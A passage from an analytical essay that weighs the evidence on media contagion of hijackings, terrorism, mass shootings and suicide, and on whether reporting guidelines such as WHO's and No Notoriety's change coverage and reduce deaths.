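If only successes inspire imitators, better security also prevents the attempts that successful hijackings would have inspired. Holden attributed 85% of ransom attempts to earlier successes. At two new attempts per success, this implies that about 43% of attempts succeeded. Each attempt then leads to 0.85 others on average, and a single spontaneous one eventually produces 1/(1 − 0.85), or 6.7 attempts including itself. If security cut the success rate to 10%, the total would be 1/(1 − 0.20), or 1.25. Hijackings of flights from American airports fell from 39 in 1969 to two in 1973. American airports installed metal detectors in early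 1973, but Cuba also agreed that winter to return or prosecute hijackers, so the two effects are difficult to separate.

Dugan and colleagues tested the idea on 826 attempts around the world between 1947 and 1985, and found that new attempts came sooner after a run of successes. They also concluded that recent attempts did not have this effect when successes and failures were counted together, but their published table appears to contradict this. In the table, a longer gap before one attempt goes with a longer wait for the next, which means that attempts cluster in time. Success may therefore strengthen contagion without being necessary for it.

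Runs of successes had no detectable effect on the 123 terrorist hijackings in the data. The estimate is too imprecise to show that terrorists really differ from other hijackers, but there is a good reason why they might. The official definition of success would count the attacks of 11 September 2001 as failures, because the hijackers died. Someone who hijacks an aircraft to publicise a cause may get that publicity even if the police arrest everyone involved. Calling the value of the attention A, the condition becomes

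A + p × B > (1 − p) × C

Suppose B and C are both worth 100 and p is 0.1. A would-be hijacker who wants only money has an expected gain of 10 and an expected loss of 90, so he does not attempt the hijacking. If attention (A) is worth another 100, his expected gain rises to 110 and exceeds the expected loss. Better security lowers p but does not reduce A, which depends partly on what journalists do.

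### What sceptics dispute

Many scholars doubt that news coverage has much effect on terrorism. START, a research centre at the University of Maryland, reviewed the evidence in *Media focus on VEO activity can increase VEO activity* (2012) and judged it mixed, with more negative findings than positive ones. (VEO stands for violent extremist organisation.) In 1992 Nelson and Scott found that past coverage did not help to predict attacks. In 2007 Rohner and Frey, using 87 months of data, found that it did. Neither result shows whether coverage causes attacks, because coverage could predict attacks simply by rising when journalists expect a campaign of violence. The review predates Jetter's studies, which try to deal with this problem.

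The review also cites the political scientist Cindy Combs, who pointed out that hijackings declined in the 1980s despite many articles about them. Her example shows that coverage alone is not enough to sustain a wave of attacks, but coverage may still have some effect, since better airport security could explain the decline. In *Dynamics of terrorism*, Hamilton and Hamilton (1983) fitted contagion models to 16 countries and found some evidence that waves of terrorism were easier to reverse in poorer and less democratic societies, perhaps because governments there could use repression more easily.

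Robert Picard wrote that the literature blaming the media contained no credible evidence of cause and effect. Nacos objects that he relied on research from the 1940s and 1950s, and that later work found the media to have much stronger effects on audiences. But the later work she mentions is mostly about how news influences what people think about, so it does not provide the evidence Picard said was missing.

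Other sceptics argue that groups learn tactics from one another more than from the news. Nacos quotes the political scientist Mia Bloom, who found that some factions were trained by other organisations to carry out suicide attacks, while others copied what they had seen from afar. Either process could produce a series of similar attacks in different countries, so the pattern alone cannot show that the news was responsible. Direct training is the more likely explanation when a tactic takes practice.

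Direct contact explains less well why a group turns to terrorism at all. Nacos cites a study by Midlarsky, Crenshaw and Yoshida of the spread of terrorism in the 1960s and 1970s. They concluded that West European radicals had drawn inspiration from the mass media and decided to adopt terrorism before they met Palestinian groups. A founder of a West German group recalled that television news had prompted his own turn to violence. His memory may be accurate, but an attacker may also find it convenient to blame the news.

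### Attention, justification and technique

Part of this disagreement arises because coverage can have three different effects. It can bring attention to an attacker or a cause, offer justification for believing that violence is right or necessary, and teach techniques for carrying out or publicising an attack. Nacos similarly distinguishes "inspirational" contagion, which can create new terrorists, from the copying of tactics, which matters mainly to people who have already chosen violence.

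Jetter's studies measured only the amount of coverage, so they provide evidence about attention but cannot show whether reporting a group's arguments or methods does additional harm. A news report can give a group attention, spread its arguments or describe its methods without doing the other two. For instance, it can cover an attack at length but leave out the attacker's reasons. The same is true of fiction and forecasts, since an AI takeover scenario gives no attacker any attention, but a reader might find in it a justification for violence against AI companies.

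On 15 March 2019, a man killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, streamed the attack live on Facebook and published a long text defending it. He did not need journalists to reach an audience. Facebook said that fewer than 200 people watched the video live, but that it removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours. New Zealand's main news organisations later agreed on rules to keep coverage of his trial from spreading his message, but these could not affect the copies already online.

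Later attackers adopted the Christchurch attacker's justification for violence, his use of livestreaming for publicity, or both. Six weeks after Christchurch, a man who attacked a synagogue in Poway, California, published a text crediting the Christchurch attacker and tried to stream his own attack. In August 2019, a gunman in El Paso, Texas, endorsed the Christchurch text in one of his own but did not stream his attack. That October, a man who attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, streamed his attack and later said at his trial that Christchurch had influenced him. In May 2022, a gunman in Buffalo, New York, streamed his attack and copied long passages of the Christchurch text into his own.

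These attackers named the Christchurch gunman as their model and reproduced specific features of his attack, which is strong evidence of imitation. Like other copycats, they might have turned to violence without him, and the ideas in his text were circulating before 2019. But his influence did not depend on their belonging to a group that could have trained them, so the sceptics' argument about direct contact is weaker for attackers who act alone. His influence did not always depend on the press either. The Buffalo gunman wrote that he first came across the Christchurch attack in a short clip on an online message board.

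## What reporting guidelines ask for, rule by rule

Health bodies, campaigners and journalists have written many rules for reporting on suicide and violence. The most detailed set for suicide is in *Preventing suicide* (2023), the World Health Organization (WHO) guide for media professionals. It is now in its fourth edition and lists six "dos" and eight "don'ts". WHO also published a companion guide for film-makers in 2019, and says the same core principles apply to film and the stage. In the United States, Reporting on Suicide publishes recommendations that pair each thing to avoid with something to write instead. The charity Suicide Awareness Voices of Education (SAVE) led the drafting of these and of *Recommendations for Reporting on Mass Shootings*.

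The guidelines differ more than their common purpose would suggest. In *Systematic comparison of recommendations for safe messaging about suicide in public communications*, Mishara and Dargis compared 24 guidelines and found no recommendation common to all of them. The guidelines agreed more on what to avoid than on what to add.

The evidence for the rules varies too. Some rules have direct evidence, meaning that researchers have compared coverage that follows the rule with coverage that breaks it. Others have only indirect evidence, which shows that the process behind the rule exists, for example that people sometimes copy a method they have read about. The rest are plausible but have neither kind of evidence.

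### Method and place

Rules against method detail are meant to stop readers from learning how to do something. WHO advises journalists to leave the method out and, if a death involved drugs, not to print the brand, the quantity or how the person obtained them. An editor who decides the method has to appear should mention it once, in general terms, in the middle of the story. WHO urges particular care with unusual methods, because they make a death seem more newsworthy and reporting them can lead others to try them.

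The rule on places has the same purpose. WHO asks journalists not to name or picture a site known for suicides, or dwell on how many have happened there. Reporting on Suicide allows a general location, such as a home in a particular part of a city.

Most of the evidence for these rules is indirect, because the studies of celebrity deaths and new methods did not compare reports that gave the method with reports that withheld it. A study by Madelyn Gould and colleagues, which WHO summarises, comes closer to that comparison by examining clusters of teenage suicides in the United States between 1988 and 1996. Newspaper stories about the first death in a cluster were more likely to describe the method in detail than stories about suicides that no cluster followed. They were also more likely to name the person, mention a suicide note and appear on the front page. These features tend to occur together,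 so the study cannot isolate the effect of method detail. A death that shocks a town may also get more coverage and affect more teenagers regardless of what the newspaper prints.

Guidance on mass shootings is much less strict about method. SAVE asks editors to crop weapons out of photographs, but has no general rule against describing how an attack was carried out. One reason may be that the public needs this information to judge the police response and the law.

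### Names, photographs and writings

Leaving out personal details about someone who died by suicide can limit how much readers identify with them. Reporting on Suicide gives the example of a report that a student had been captain of the swim team, class president and popular, and suggests saying instead that he had many friends. WHO advises against pictures of the scene, and asks journalists to get the family's explicit permission before using a photograph of someone who was not widely known. It says vulnerable readers may remember such pictures during a later crisis of their own. Journalists can say that the person left a note but should not report what it said, since the contents may romanticise the death or make readers identify with the writer.

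The evidence here is indirect. It comes mainly from the larger rises in suicide after the deaths of entertainers, whose names newspapers could not realistically withhold. For celebrities, WHO instead asks reporters to wait until the cause of death is known, and to write about the person's life and the harm the death has done to others.

After an attack, withholding a name also denies the attacker fame. Two American campaigns have pressed for this. Tom and Caren Teves founded No Notoriety after their son was killed in a cinema shooting in 2012, and they set out its rules in *Q & A with Our Founders*. A police training centre at Texas State University runs Don't Name Them, and KSAT's *FBI to media* reports that the FBI has urged news organisations to follow it. Nieman Reports' *When you see me on the news, you’ll know who I am* explains that neither campaign wants names withheld altogether.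 Don't Name Them asks police not to sensationalise attackers' names in briefings, and says the name is no longer part of the story once the attacker has been caught.

The criminologists Lankford and Madfis (2018) go further in *Don't Name Them, Don't Show Them, but Report Everything Else*, asking news organisations to stop publishing the names and faces of mass shooters, including past ones.

Editors in New Zealand were more worried about ideas. In April 2019, senior editors from the country's five main news companies signed an agreement on covering the trial of the man accused of the Christchurch attack (NZ Media Freedom Committee, 2019). They agreed to limit coverage of statements that "actively champion white supremacist or terrorist ideology", including the accused's manifesto, as far as open justice allowed. Without that qualification, they also agreed not to report symbols or hand signals,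 and to blur any they could not keep out of a picture. They would send experienced reporters where possible. The accused pleaded guilty in 2020, so the agreement was never applied to a full trial.

| Guideline | Attacker's name | Attacker's picture | Manifesto or other writings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No Notoriety | Once per piece, never in a headline | Not on the top half of a front page | Never print |
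| SAVE | Not often | Sparingly, showing only the face | Quote only if it adds important information |
| Lankford and Madfis | Never | Only with the face obscured | No limit |
| New Zealand editors | No limit | Blur extremist symbols and signals | Limit as far as open justice allows |

No Notoriety, SAVE, and Lankford and Madfis make an exception while an attacker is at large, because the public may help find him. SAVE also allows his photograph if police are still looking for victims.

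The evidence for withholding attackers' names is also indirect. Some attackers wanted fame or had role models, but the studies of news coverage did not test whether naming the attacker makes a difference.

### The case for reporting everything else

Lankford and Madfis begin with the attackers' desire for fame. They cite 24 who clearly had this motive, and report that fame-seekers kill and wound more than twice as many people as other active shooters. They think this is because attackers expect a higher death toll to bring more coverage. That expectation is accurate, since the New York Times was more likely to feature mass murderers who had more victims. Condemning an attacker does not remove the reward, because some would rather be infamous than unknown. If no news organisation published names or faces, no attacker would gain personal fame, however many people he killed.

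They also expect fewer copycat acts, because an anonymous attacker is harder to admire. By one count they cite, a single school shooting in 1999 inspired at least 21 copycat attacks and 53 foiled plots in the United States over 15 years. They do not estimate how many attacks their proposal would prevent.

Reporting everything except the attacker's name and face serves two purposes. Researchers rely on press reports for data about attackers. Relatives and friends have prevented many attacks by reporting something they noticed, and they may recognise the warning signs sooner if they have read about earlier cases. Lankford and Madfis argue that a name and a face contribute nothing to either purpose. They also hope that journalists will accept a rule that requires them to leave out so little.

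They offer a Canadian example to show that such coverage is possible. After a 17-year-old was accused of killing four people in Saskatchewan in 2016, a national newspaper reconstructed the attack moment by moment. It interviewed people who knew the suspect and printed a message he had sent, but did not name or show him. This is good evidence that journalists can report an attack fully without naming the suspect, but weaker evidence that they would choose to. Canadian news organisations could not identify him because of his age, so none risked losing readers to a rival that did.

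Another precedent that Lankford and Madfis cite supports a stricter rule than the one they propose. When a spectator runs onto the field, American television networks turn the camera away from the whole incident, because they do not want to reward the spectator or encourage others. Lankford and Madfis would let networks show an attack with the attacker's face blurred.

The criminologist James Alan Fox thinks names are the wrong detail to withhold. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Should mass shooters remain nameless?*, he instead blames coverage of killers' writings and backgrounds, which "unnecessarily humanizes them". His point is serious, because a reader can identify with an attacker without knowing his name. The Canadian newspaper reported that the suspect had been bullied relentlessly, and a bullied reader could identify with that. Lankford and Madfis themselves say that some imitators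 sympathise with an attacker's grievance and are not looking for fame.

Their proposal also puts no limit on manifestos. The Christchurch text could have influenced later attackers even if its author had been anonymous. SAVE's rule seems better here because it lets a journalist quote the few lines that explain a motive but gives no reason to publish the rest.

### Praise and choice of words

Some rules aim to keep suicide from looking admirable or ordinary. WHO tells journalists not to romanticise suicide or present it as a solution to problems. Reporting on Suicide warns against suggesting that a man who took out life insurance died to save his family, and recommends saying only that he cared deeply about them. Both prefer "increase" or "rise" to "epidemic", which makes suicide sound common. SAVE similarly advises against portraying a mass shooter as a hero, a victim or a tortured soul,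 or showing him in military-style clothing.

Rankings such as "the deadliest shooting since" give the next attacker a record to beat. SAVE advises against them. Poynter (2017), an American journalism institute, advises keeping them out of tweets and teasers but allows them in longer reports that give some context.

Some indirect evidence supports these rules. WHO cites research by Jane Pirkis and colleagues in which suicides rose after repetitive stories that described methods and reinforced common misconceptions. The case for rules about individual words is only plausible, and often it doesn't concern imitation. WHO advises against "committed suicide" because the phrase suggests a crime and adds to the stigma felt by bereaved families. Stigma can also discourage people from seeking help, so journalists have to make it seem normal to talk about suicidal thoughts without making suicide seem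 normal.

Language in terrorism coverage can also spread fear and hostility. According to a summary by the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe, UNESCO's handbook for journalists, *Terrorism and the Media* (2017), asks reporters to think carefully about whom they quote and which messages they pass on. They should not speculate in the confusion after an attack, and should remember that terrorism causes fear out of proportion to the actual risk. Above all, they should avoid encouraging division, hatred and radicalisation. A report could follow all this advice and still give a terrorist group the attention it wanted. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre, accepts that news organisations cannot entirely avoid publicising terrorists, and suggests that stories of resilience can reduce the propaganda effect.

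### Prominence and repetition

Even a careful report may harm a few susceptible readers, and a prominent report reaches more of them. WHO therefore advises newspapers to put stories about a suicide on an inside page, and broadcasters to run them later in the programme. It also advises news organisations not to repeat a story unnecessarily, even when they have new information. They should not run a live blog about a high-profile suicide or leave readers' comments unmoderated.

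The evidence for these rules is more direct, though still observational. Phillips found that suicides rose more after stories that stayed on the front page longer, and front-page placement was one of the features that distinguished the stories at the start of teenage suicide clusters. A one-page summary from Reporting on Suicide (2024) calls duration, frequency and prominence the most influential factors in contagion. The research can't establish this, because editors give the most space to deaths that would have affected many people anyway.

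The guidelines disagree about headlines. WHO would leave out the word "suicide", except in articles about prevention. Reporting on Suicide gives a model headline that says a named musician died by suicide. This wording is clearer and avoids hinting at hidden details, but it shows the cause of death to everyone who glances at the page. Headlines that used the word were also more common in coverage of the first deaths in teenage suicide clusters, which favours WHO's rule.

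WHO warns that flooding a community with stories about suicide can do harm even if the stories are helpful. But *Reporting on Suicide*, from the American broadcast journalists' association RTDNA, points out that without any coverage, a community may find it harder to notice a problem and organise help. If suicides rise at a particular school, for instance, silence could delay the response.

### Causes, help and coping

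The remaining rules address despair. WHO asks journalists not to attribute a suicide to a single cause, because suicide always has several. It adds that readers who have been through the experience given as the cause, such as the end of a relationship, may identify with the person who died. This argument is plausible, but little evidence supports it specifically.

The rule is also hard to follow. Reporting on Suicide advises against writing that a man took his own life because he lost his job, and suggests writing that he died after years of battling depression. The suggested wording replaces one apparent cause with another, and WHO lists as a myth the belief that only people with mental health conditions are suicidal. For mass shootings, SAVE asks reporters to explain that many factors contribute and that most people with a mental illness are not violent.

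Every report should also say where readers can get help, preferably at the beginning. WHO recommends checking the contact details regularly and listing only a few services, because readers may not know which to choose from a long list. The evidence for including help information is mixed, since suicides fell after Logic's song about a crisis line but tended to rise after Austrian newspaper articles that gave contact details.

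The recommendation to publish stories about people who coped with a crisis has the best evidence of any, including randomised trials in which such stories slightly reduced suicidal thoughts. WHO cautions against making the person seem heroic or miraculously cured, because recovery may then look out of reach. It also suggests featuring several people so that more readers can identify with one of them. Identification is useful here, although many of the other rules try to limit it.

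WHO advises journalists to state the facts about suicide without first repeating the myths, because readers tend to remember the myths. It also tells them never to interview children who have lost a parent to suicide, in order to protect the children, regardless of the interview's effect on readers.

### Journalists' objections

Journalists have objected most strongly to the rules on names. Erik Wemple, a media critic at the Washington Post, told Nieman Reports that withholding information about someone who shoots people in a school or church begins to conflict with the public's right to know. No Notoriety answers that people need to know why and how an attack happened and what sort of person carried it out, which does not require a name. This is true of most readers, but without a name it is much harder for outsiders to check a newspaper's account against court records, or to find out whether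 officials ignored earlier warnings about the attacker. Lankford and Madfis dismiss a name as a sequence of letters that tells us nothing, and so overlook its use in holding newspapers and officials to account.

Kelly McBride, a media ethicist at Poynter, says in CNNMoney's *No Notoriety urges news media to avoid naming Orlando shooter* (2016) that naming an attacker provides context, helps to identify trends and "prevents misinformation". If reporters withhold the name, people online may wrongly name someone innocent. Lankford and Madfis expect names to leak, but argue that appearing on a message board will not satisfy fame-seekers, who want to be on every screen. That answers the worry about fame but not the one about false accusations. No Notoriety's rule of one mention per piece addresses both better, since readers learn the correct name and the attacker gets little publicity.

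Publishing names and photographs may also help the police get information. An article on Policy Forum, an Australian website, argued that readers who recognise a terrorist's photograph can give the police useful tips, and that a complete news blackout is impossible anyway. The exception for fugitives only partly addresses this. Kyle Clark, a television presenter in Denver, thinks local viewers should see a suspect's name and face on the first day and at the first court appearance, in case they know something. After that he uses the name less and less. NPR, the American public radio network, has taken a similar position. Its standards editor told staff that they need not repeat an attacker's name endlessly, and praised a report that discussed gun regulation after the Las Vegas shooting without naming the gunman.

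Another objection, from Wemple, is that sheriffs and police chiefs should not tell journalists what to publish. No Notoriety replies that it is asking for voluntary restraint, not censorship. But Lankford and Madfis recommend publicly criticising individual news organisations that keep naming attackers, and praising those that stop. Their plan is still voluntary, though an editor facing a boycott might feel forced to comply.

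Campaigners can also point out that news organisations already withhold information when they think lives are at stake. The New York Times led a media blackout on the kidnapping of its own correspondent in Afghanistan until he escaped. Tom Teves has asked why journalists would do this for a colleague and not for his son. The comparison fairly answers the claim that journalists never hold back news, but the kidnapped man was one identifiable person in immediate danger, while the people anonymity might protect are unknown and the benefit is uncertain.

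The New Zealand agreement also raised the issue of open justice. *Gordon Campbell on the Christchurch shooter trial coverage* argues that when a defendant's liberty is at stake, the press should report his reasons in full, however repulsive they are. A similar rule, Campbell wrote, would have limited coverage of Nelson Mandela's defence of his actions. He also noted that foreign news organisations had not signed, so people abroad might learn more about the trial than New Zealanders. Norway's press had fully reported the trial of a neo-Nazi mass murderer, which Campbell thought only made the man look pathetic and deluded.

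Part of Campbell's criticism targets a press summary that said the editors would not quote the manifesto at all. The agreement itself says only that they would limit coverage of it, as far as open justice allows. His Norwegian example also concerns the general public's reaction, whereas contagion depends on a few susceptible people who may admire what everyone else finds pathetic. His warning about Mandela is harder to answer, because a rule against "terrorist ideology" depends on who applies the label. Editors who adopt the rule for an easy case may later face a government that wants them to apply it to its opponents.

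### How the rules are kept

Hardly any of these rules are compulsory, so the organisations behind them have often involved journalists in the drafting to encourage others to follow them. The partners in the American suicide recommendations included newspaper editors, press photographers and Poynter. Journalists, editors and producers also helped with UNESCO's handbook, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Publishes Handbook for Covering Terrorism*. The New Zealand editors wrote their own rules and could change them only if every editor signed the change. Their agreement set no penalty for breaking the rules.

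Some guideline bodies offer practical help. Australia's Mindframe programme reviews scripts, storyboards and trailers for free and trains production staff. Such help may suit fiction better than a list of prohibitions, since a writer can ask how to remove what might do harm and keep the scene effective.

According to the WHO, some countries' codes of practice for media professionals now include the national guidelines on suicide. In Britain, the code enforced by the press regulator IPSO includes a rule against excessive detail about the method of a suicide. IPSO can require a newspaper to publish a ruling against it only if the newspaper is a member. Elsewhere, compliance depends largely on individual editors and reporters. *Using the Responsible Suicide Reporting Model to increase adherence* describes journalists' use of the suicide guidelines as "uneven at best".

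Courts can order the press to withhold someone's identity, but usually for reasons other than preventing contagion. A New Zealand judge ordered the media to blur the Christchurch suspect's face to protect his right to a fair trial. Some outlets that complied also published other pictures that showed his face.

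## Whether guidelines change reporting and save lives

A guideline can save lives only if journalists follow it and the changed reports lead to fewer deaths. Researchers have studied the first step much more than the second. In *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*, Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026) pooled 15 studies from 11 countries. Fourteen measured reporting quality, and only three counted suicides.

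### Changes in what journalists publish

The 14 studies compared articles published before a guideline's release with articles published afterwards. The pooled measure is a risk ratio, which is the share of later articles that followed a rule divided by the share of earlier articles that did. If half of the earlier articles left out the method and two-thirds of the later ones did, the ratio is 1.33.

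| Rule | Studies | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Educate the public about suicide | 13 | 1.56 (1.30 to 1.88) |
| Leave out the method | 12 | 1.33 (1.15 to 1.53) |
| Avoid giving a single cause | 10 | 1.16 (1.02 to 1.33) |
| Say where to get help | 8 | 3.48 (0.92 to 13.10) |
| Report stories of coping | 7 | 2.04 (0.83 to 5.03) |
| Keep sensational language out of headlines | 12 | 1.06 (0.99 to 1.13) |
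| Leave out photographs, video and links | 11 | 0.99 (0.94 to 1.04) |
| Leave out what a suicide note said | 6 | 0.96 (0.93 to 1.00) |

The review covered 13 rules, and only the first three in the table showed a clear improvement. A low ratio may mean that most articles already followed the rule, rather than that journalists ignored it. If 90% of articles already follow a rule, its ratio cannot exceed 1.11.

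*Changes in Media Reporting Quality and Suicides Following National Media Engagement* (Sinyor, Ekstein and colleagues, 2024) compared 450 Toronto news articles from before a national campaign for better suicide reporting with 218 from after it. The ratios of change depend heavily on the starting point. Photographs of the person who had died fell from 17.1% of articles to 0.5%, but the share of articles without one rose by a ratio of only 1.20 because it was already 82.9%. Details of where to find help rose from 1.1% to 28.0% of articles, a ratio of about 25, although most articles still left them out.

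The share of Toronto articles that mentioned the method fell from 52.7% to 17.9%, partly because fewer articles focused on a particular person's death or suicidal behaviour (78.2% before the campaign and 34.4% after it). An article about suicide policy usually doesn't have a method to mention. If only the articles about a particular person ever mentioned a method, the share of those that did so fell from 67% to 52%, a much smaller improvement. Detailed descriptions of the method appeared in 12.0% of articles before the campaign and 17.0% after it, a difference that could be due to chance. Simplistic explanations of a suicide rose from 8.7% to 20.6%.

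The other studies in the review have similar weaknesses. None could show how reporting would have changed without a guideline, and in one, researchers measured reporting more than eight years after the guideline's release. For the rule about single causes, there were signs that small studies with unfavourable results had gone unpublished. The evidence that journalists leave out the method more often is stronger, because the improvement was larger and coders can judge more objectively whether a story mentions the method.

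### The pooled estimate for suicides

For suicides, the pooled rate ratio is 0.97, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.11. In a country with 1,000 suicides a year, that would mean 30 fewer suicides, but the data are compatible with anything from 160 fewer to 110 more. One of the three studies is Austrian and two are Canadian, and their results differed so much (I² was 98.6%) that the average is a poor guide to either country. The ratio compares suicide rates before and after each guideline, so it also includes the effects of anything else that changed over those years.

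With an interval this wide, a realistic benefit would be indistinguishable from no effect. If a country has two heavily reported celebrity suicides a year, and each raises suicides by 13% for 28 days, the extra deaths come to about 2% of the annual total (0.13 × 56/365). A guideline that prevented all of them would produce a ratio of about 0.98. Sinyor and colleagues cite an estimate that Australia's guidelines prevented more than 100 suicides over five years. Australia has about 3,000 suicides a year, so that is less than 1% of the five-year total. This would be a good result for an inexpensive measure, but national suicide totals often change by more than 1% from year to year for other reasons.

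### The Vienna subway

Vienna is the classic case of a guideline that seems to have saved lives. Suicides on the city's subway, whose first sections opened in 1978, rose sharply from 1984, and newspapers covered them dramatically. The Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention drew up guidelines and took them to the press in mid-1987. The press agreed not to report such cases, according to Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess in *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway* (1994). Subway suicides fell by 75% in the second half of 1987 and stayed low for five years. Suicides and attempts together fell from 19 in the first half of 1987 to three in the second, according to *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*.

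Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If each of those 22 people had been equally likely to act in either half of the year, three or fewer would have acted in the second half about four times in 10,000. This calculation overstates the evidence for the guidelines, because campaigners tend to step in when numbers are at their worst, and an unusually bad half-year is often followed by a more normal one anyway. But such a return to normal would explain five low years only if the whole rise since 1984 had been temporary.

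The growth of the subway explains the rise in subway suicides better than the fall. *The socio-environmental determinants of railway suicide* cites a study in which subway suicides increased with the number of open stations during a period of heavy coverage. But Vienna kept opening stations after 1987. Austria's overall suicide rate also began to fall in about 1987, but gradually, whereas subway suicides dropped within months. Some people may have died by suicide in other ways instead, which a count of subway deaths cannot show.

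The link between the fall and the newspapers is harder to establish. Arendt, Markiewitz and Scherr point out in *News for life* that nobody systematically analysed the Viennese coverage, so the claim that it improved depends on the original researchers' impressions. The 1994 study also found no significant association between clusters of suicides and media reports. Imitation should have produced clusters after reports, but with so few deaths the test could easily have missed them. There was also no comparison city. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* lists no other test of reporting guidance at a site known for suicides.

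Even if newspapers did cause the fall in Vienna's subway suicides, they had nearly stopped covering these deaths, and in 1988 they reported none. Current guidelines call only for careful reporting, so the Viennese result may overstate what the guidelines can achieve.

Niederkrotenthaler and one of the Vienna researchers later estimated that Austria had 81 fewer suicides a year after the guidelines, with an interval from 13 to 149. That is about 4% of the roughly 2,000 suicides a year in the 1980s. They also divided the country into three areas by the cooperating newspapers' circulation, and found the clearest fall where circulation was highest. This regional pattern is better evidence than the national total, since there is no obvious reason for a new treatment or a stronger economy to have most effect where those newspapers sold best. But the areas probably differed in other ways. Suicide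 rates also fell in Germany, Switzerland and Hungary from the 1980s, so some of the Austrian decline would probably have happened without guidelines.

### Later tests in Germany, Toronto and South Korea

Arendt and his co-authors wanted to update the Vienna experiment with a comparison group. In 2019 they offered 63 German newsrooms online training built around a short video, and 22 took part. Across the German press, the number of articles giving a method or location fell by about half after each of two rounds of training. But the newsrooms that took the training did not improve more than those that declined it, so the training probably was not the cause.

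Arendt and colleagues then noticed that the trained newsrooms seemed to have fewer days with an unusual burst of harmful articles. These newsrooms accounted for four of the 13 bursts before the training and four of the 19 afterwards, a difference that chance easily explains. The paper reports a significant result (p = 0.019), but this p-value matches a mistaken comparison between the 15 bursts in untrained newsrooms after the training and the four in trained newsrooms before it.

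They also tentatively estimated that 17 fewer people died by suicide over a year in the states where the trained local newspapers were based. In a second analysis, the gap between those states and the rest of Germany widened by 32 suicides a month, or nearly 400 over a year. Estimates this far apart don't reliably measure the training's effect. It is also unclear how training could have saved lives if it did not make the trained newspapers' articles safer than the others.

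Sinyor and colleagues estimated that the Toronto area had 5.4 fewer suicides per month after the campaign, compared with an average of about 70 before it. The margin of error runs from about 12 fewer to one more. The later period included part of the pandemic. In the statistical model, higher unemployment was associated with fewer suicides, the reverse of the usual pattern, so the adjustment for the economy may have absorbed some effect of the pandemic.

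*Effect of suicide prevention law and media guidelines on copycat suicide* (Jang, Myung and colleagues, 2022), a South Korean study outside the 2026 review, examined the 30 days after each of 24 celebrity suicides between 2005 and 2017. Contagion should be strongest in those weeks, and suicides rose by 13% on average. After a suicide prevention law in 2012 and revised media guidelines in 2013, the researchers found no significant increase. This is encouraging, but the two measures came too close together to separate their effects, and suicides were already falling. The later period is also short, so the study could have missed a modest rise.

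### One celebrity's death in two countries

Robin Williams's death in 2014 allows a rough comparison between the two countries, because Canadian newspapers followed the guidelines more closely than American ones. *Media coverage of Robin Williams' suicide in the United States* (Carmichael and Whitley, 2019) compared 63 American articles from the month after his death with 66 Canadian articles from an earlier study. Of the American articles, 54% avoided detail about the method, compared with 76% of the Canadian ones, and 73% avoided romanticising the death, compared with 86%. Only 11% of the American articles and 27% of the Canadian ones included information on where to get help.

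Yet suicides rose by about 10% in both countries. They rose by a similar amount in Australia, where experts had also worked with journalists to improve coverage, according to *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*. There was no significant rise in England and Wales, where critics accused newspapers of breaking the guidelines. If following the guidelines had a large effect, suicides should have risen more in England and Wales than in Canada or Australia. A smaller effect is still possible, because Canadians could also read American coverage, and the rise in Canada might have been larger without the more careful Canadian articles.

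### What raises and lowers compliance

Scotti Requena and her co-authors think that guidelines work better when journalists help to write and promote them. Journalists did so in Australia, where advisers followed up with briefings and visits to newsrooms. Reporting there improved even on celebrity suicides, where other guidelines had less success. In Austria, the effect was clearest in regions where newspapers and guideline authors worked closely together. The researchers could not test this idea statistically in their review, because many studies did not record what anyone had done to promote the guidelines. Several of them had also worked on the studies they were interpreting.

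Competing advice probably lowers compliance. In 2014 Canadian journalists published their own guidelines, Mindset, which initially dismissed the evidence for contagion and urged reporters to cover suicides the way they cover murders. In the months after its release, detailed descriptions of methods and simplistic explanations became more common. Suicide researchers then launched a rival campaign, and the two groups gradually began to cooperate. Later editions of Mindset accept that contagion occurs. Sinyor and colleagues, who ran the campaign, believe this cooperation helped improve reporting.

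Training can change how people write, at least for a while. In an experiment described by Arendt and colleagues, journalism students wrote more careful articles after seeing material about the guidelines, especially when an expert explained them on video. But Arendt and colleagues also cite an American study in which some improvements faded and sensational headlines returned to their earlier level. Newsrooms have high turnover, so a single workshop is unlikely to have a lasting effect.

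Public criticism may work faster. In June 2018 two American celebrities died by suicide three days apart, and many people criticised coverage of the first death. Sheftall, Tissue and colleagues (2019), in *Newspaper Adherence to Media Reporting Guidelines for the Suicide Deaths*, scored ten newspapers on 14 rules. The average rose from 6.8 for the first death to 8.0 for the second, although no newspaper reached the researchers' threshold of 12. Two deaths are too few to show that criticism caused the improvement, but if it did, monitoring projects, such as one that tracks suicide reporting in India, could keep up the pressure between prominent deaths.

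Journalists seem to find it easier to leave something out than to add something. In *Suicide portrayal in the Canadian media*, Carmichael and Whitley (2018) examined 71 articles about *13 Reasons Why* and found that 88.7% did not go into the method, but only 25.4% said where to get help. In *Good News*, Whitley and Careau (2025) found steady improvement across 3,232 Canadian articles from 2019 to 2023, yet fewer than a third of those in the final year gave information about help. Stories of people who came through a crisis made up about 3% of the German articles and less than 4% of the Toronto articles. Such stories take more work than deleting a method, because they need a willing interviewee and a reporter with time to write them.

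*Adherence to suicide reporting guidelines by news shared* (2020) found that the more closely an article followed the guidelines, the more often Facebook users shared it. This should partly reassure editors who worry that careful articles will attract fewer readers, but it does not show that following the guidelines made the articles popular, since careful publications may also write better articles.

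### Withholding attackers' names

No study appears to have tested whether withholding attackers' names leads to fewer attacks. *Short-term effects of media reports on terrorism*, a randomised trial with 148 participants, compared reports that followed the recommendations on mass shootings with reports that did not. The researchers noted that evidence on such reports is lacking. A trial of readers' immediate reactions cannot show whether a potential attacker would change his mind.

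News organisations have not withheld perpetrators' names consistently enough to provide a natural test. *A comparative content analysis of newspaper coverage about extreme risk protection order* covers American articles about laws that let courts temporarily remove guns from people who may be dangerous. More than a quarter named someone who had committed gun violence, even though their subject was the law.

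Even if every news outlet complied, the effect would be hard to measure. The United States has about five public mass shootings a year. If withholding names reduced that to four, there would be 100 attacks over 25 years, compared with 125 in the 25 years before, and chance could still explain the difference. The case for withholding names therefore still depends on indirect evidence.

### When social media spread what newspapers omit

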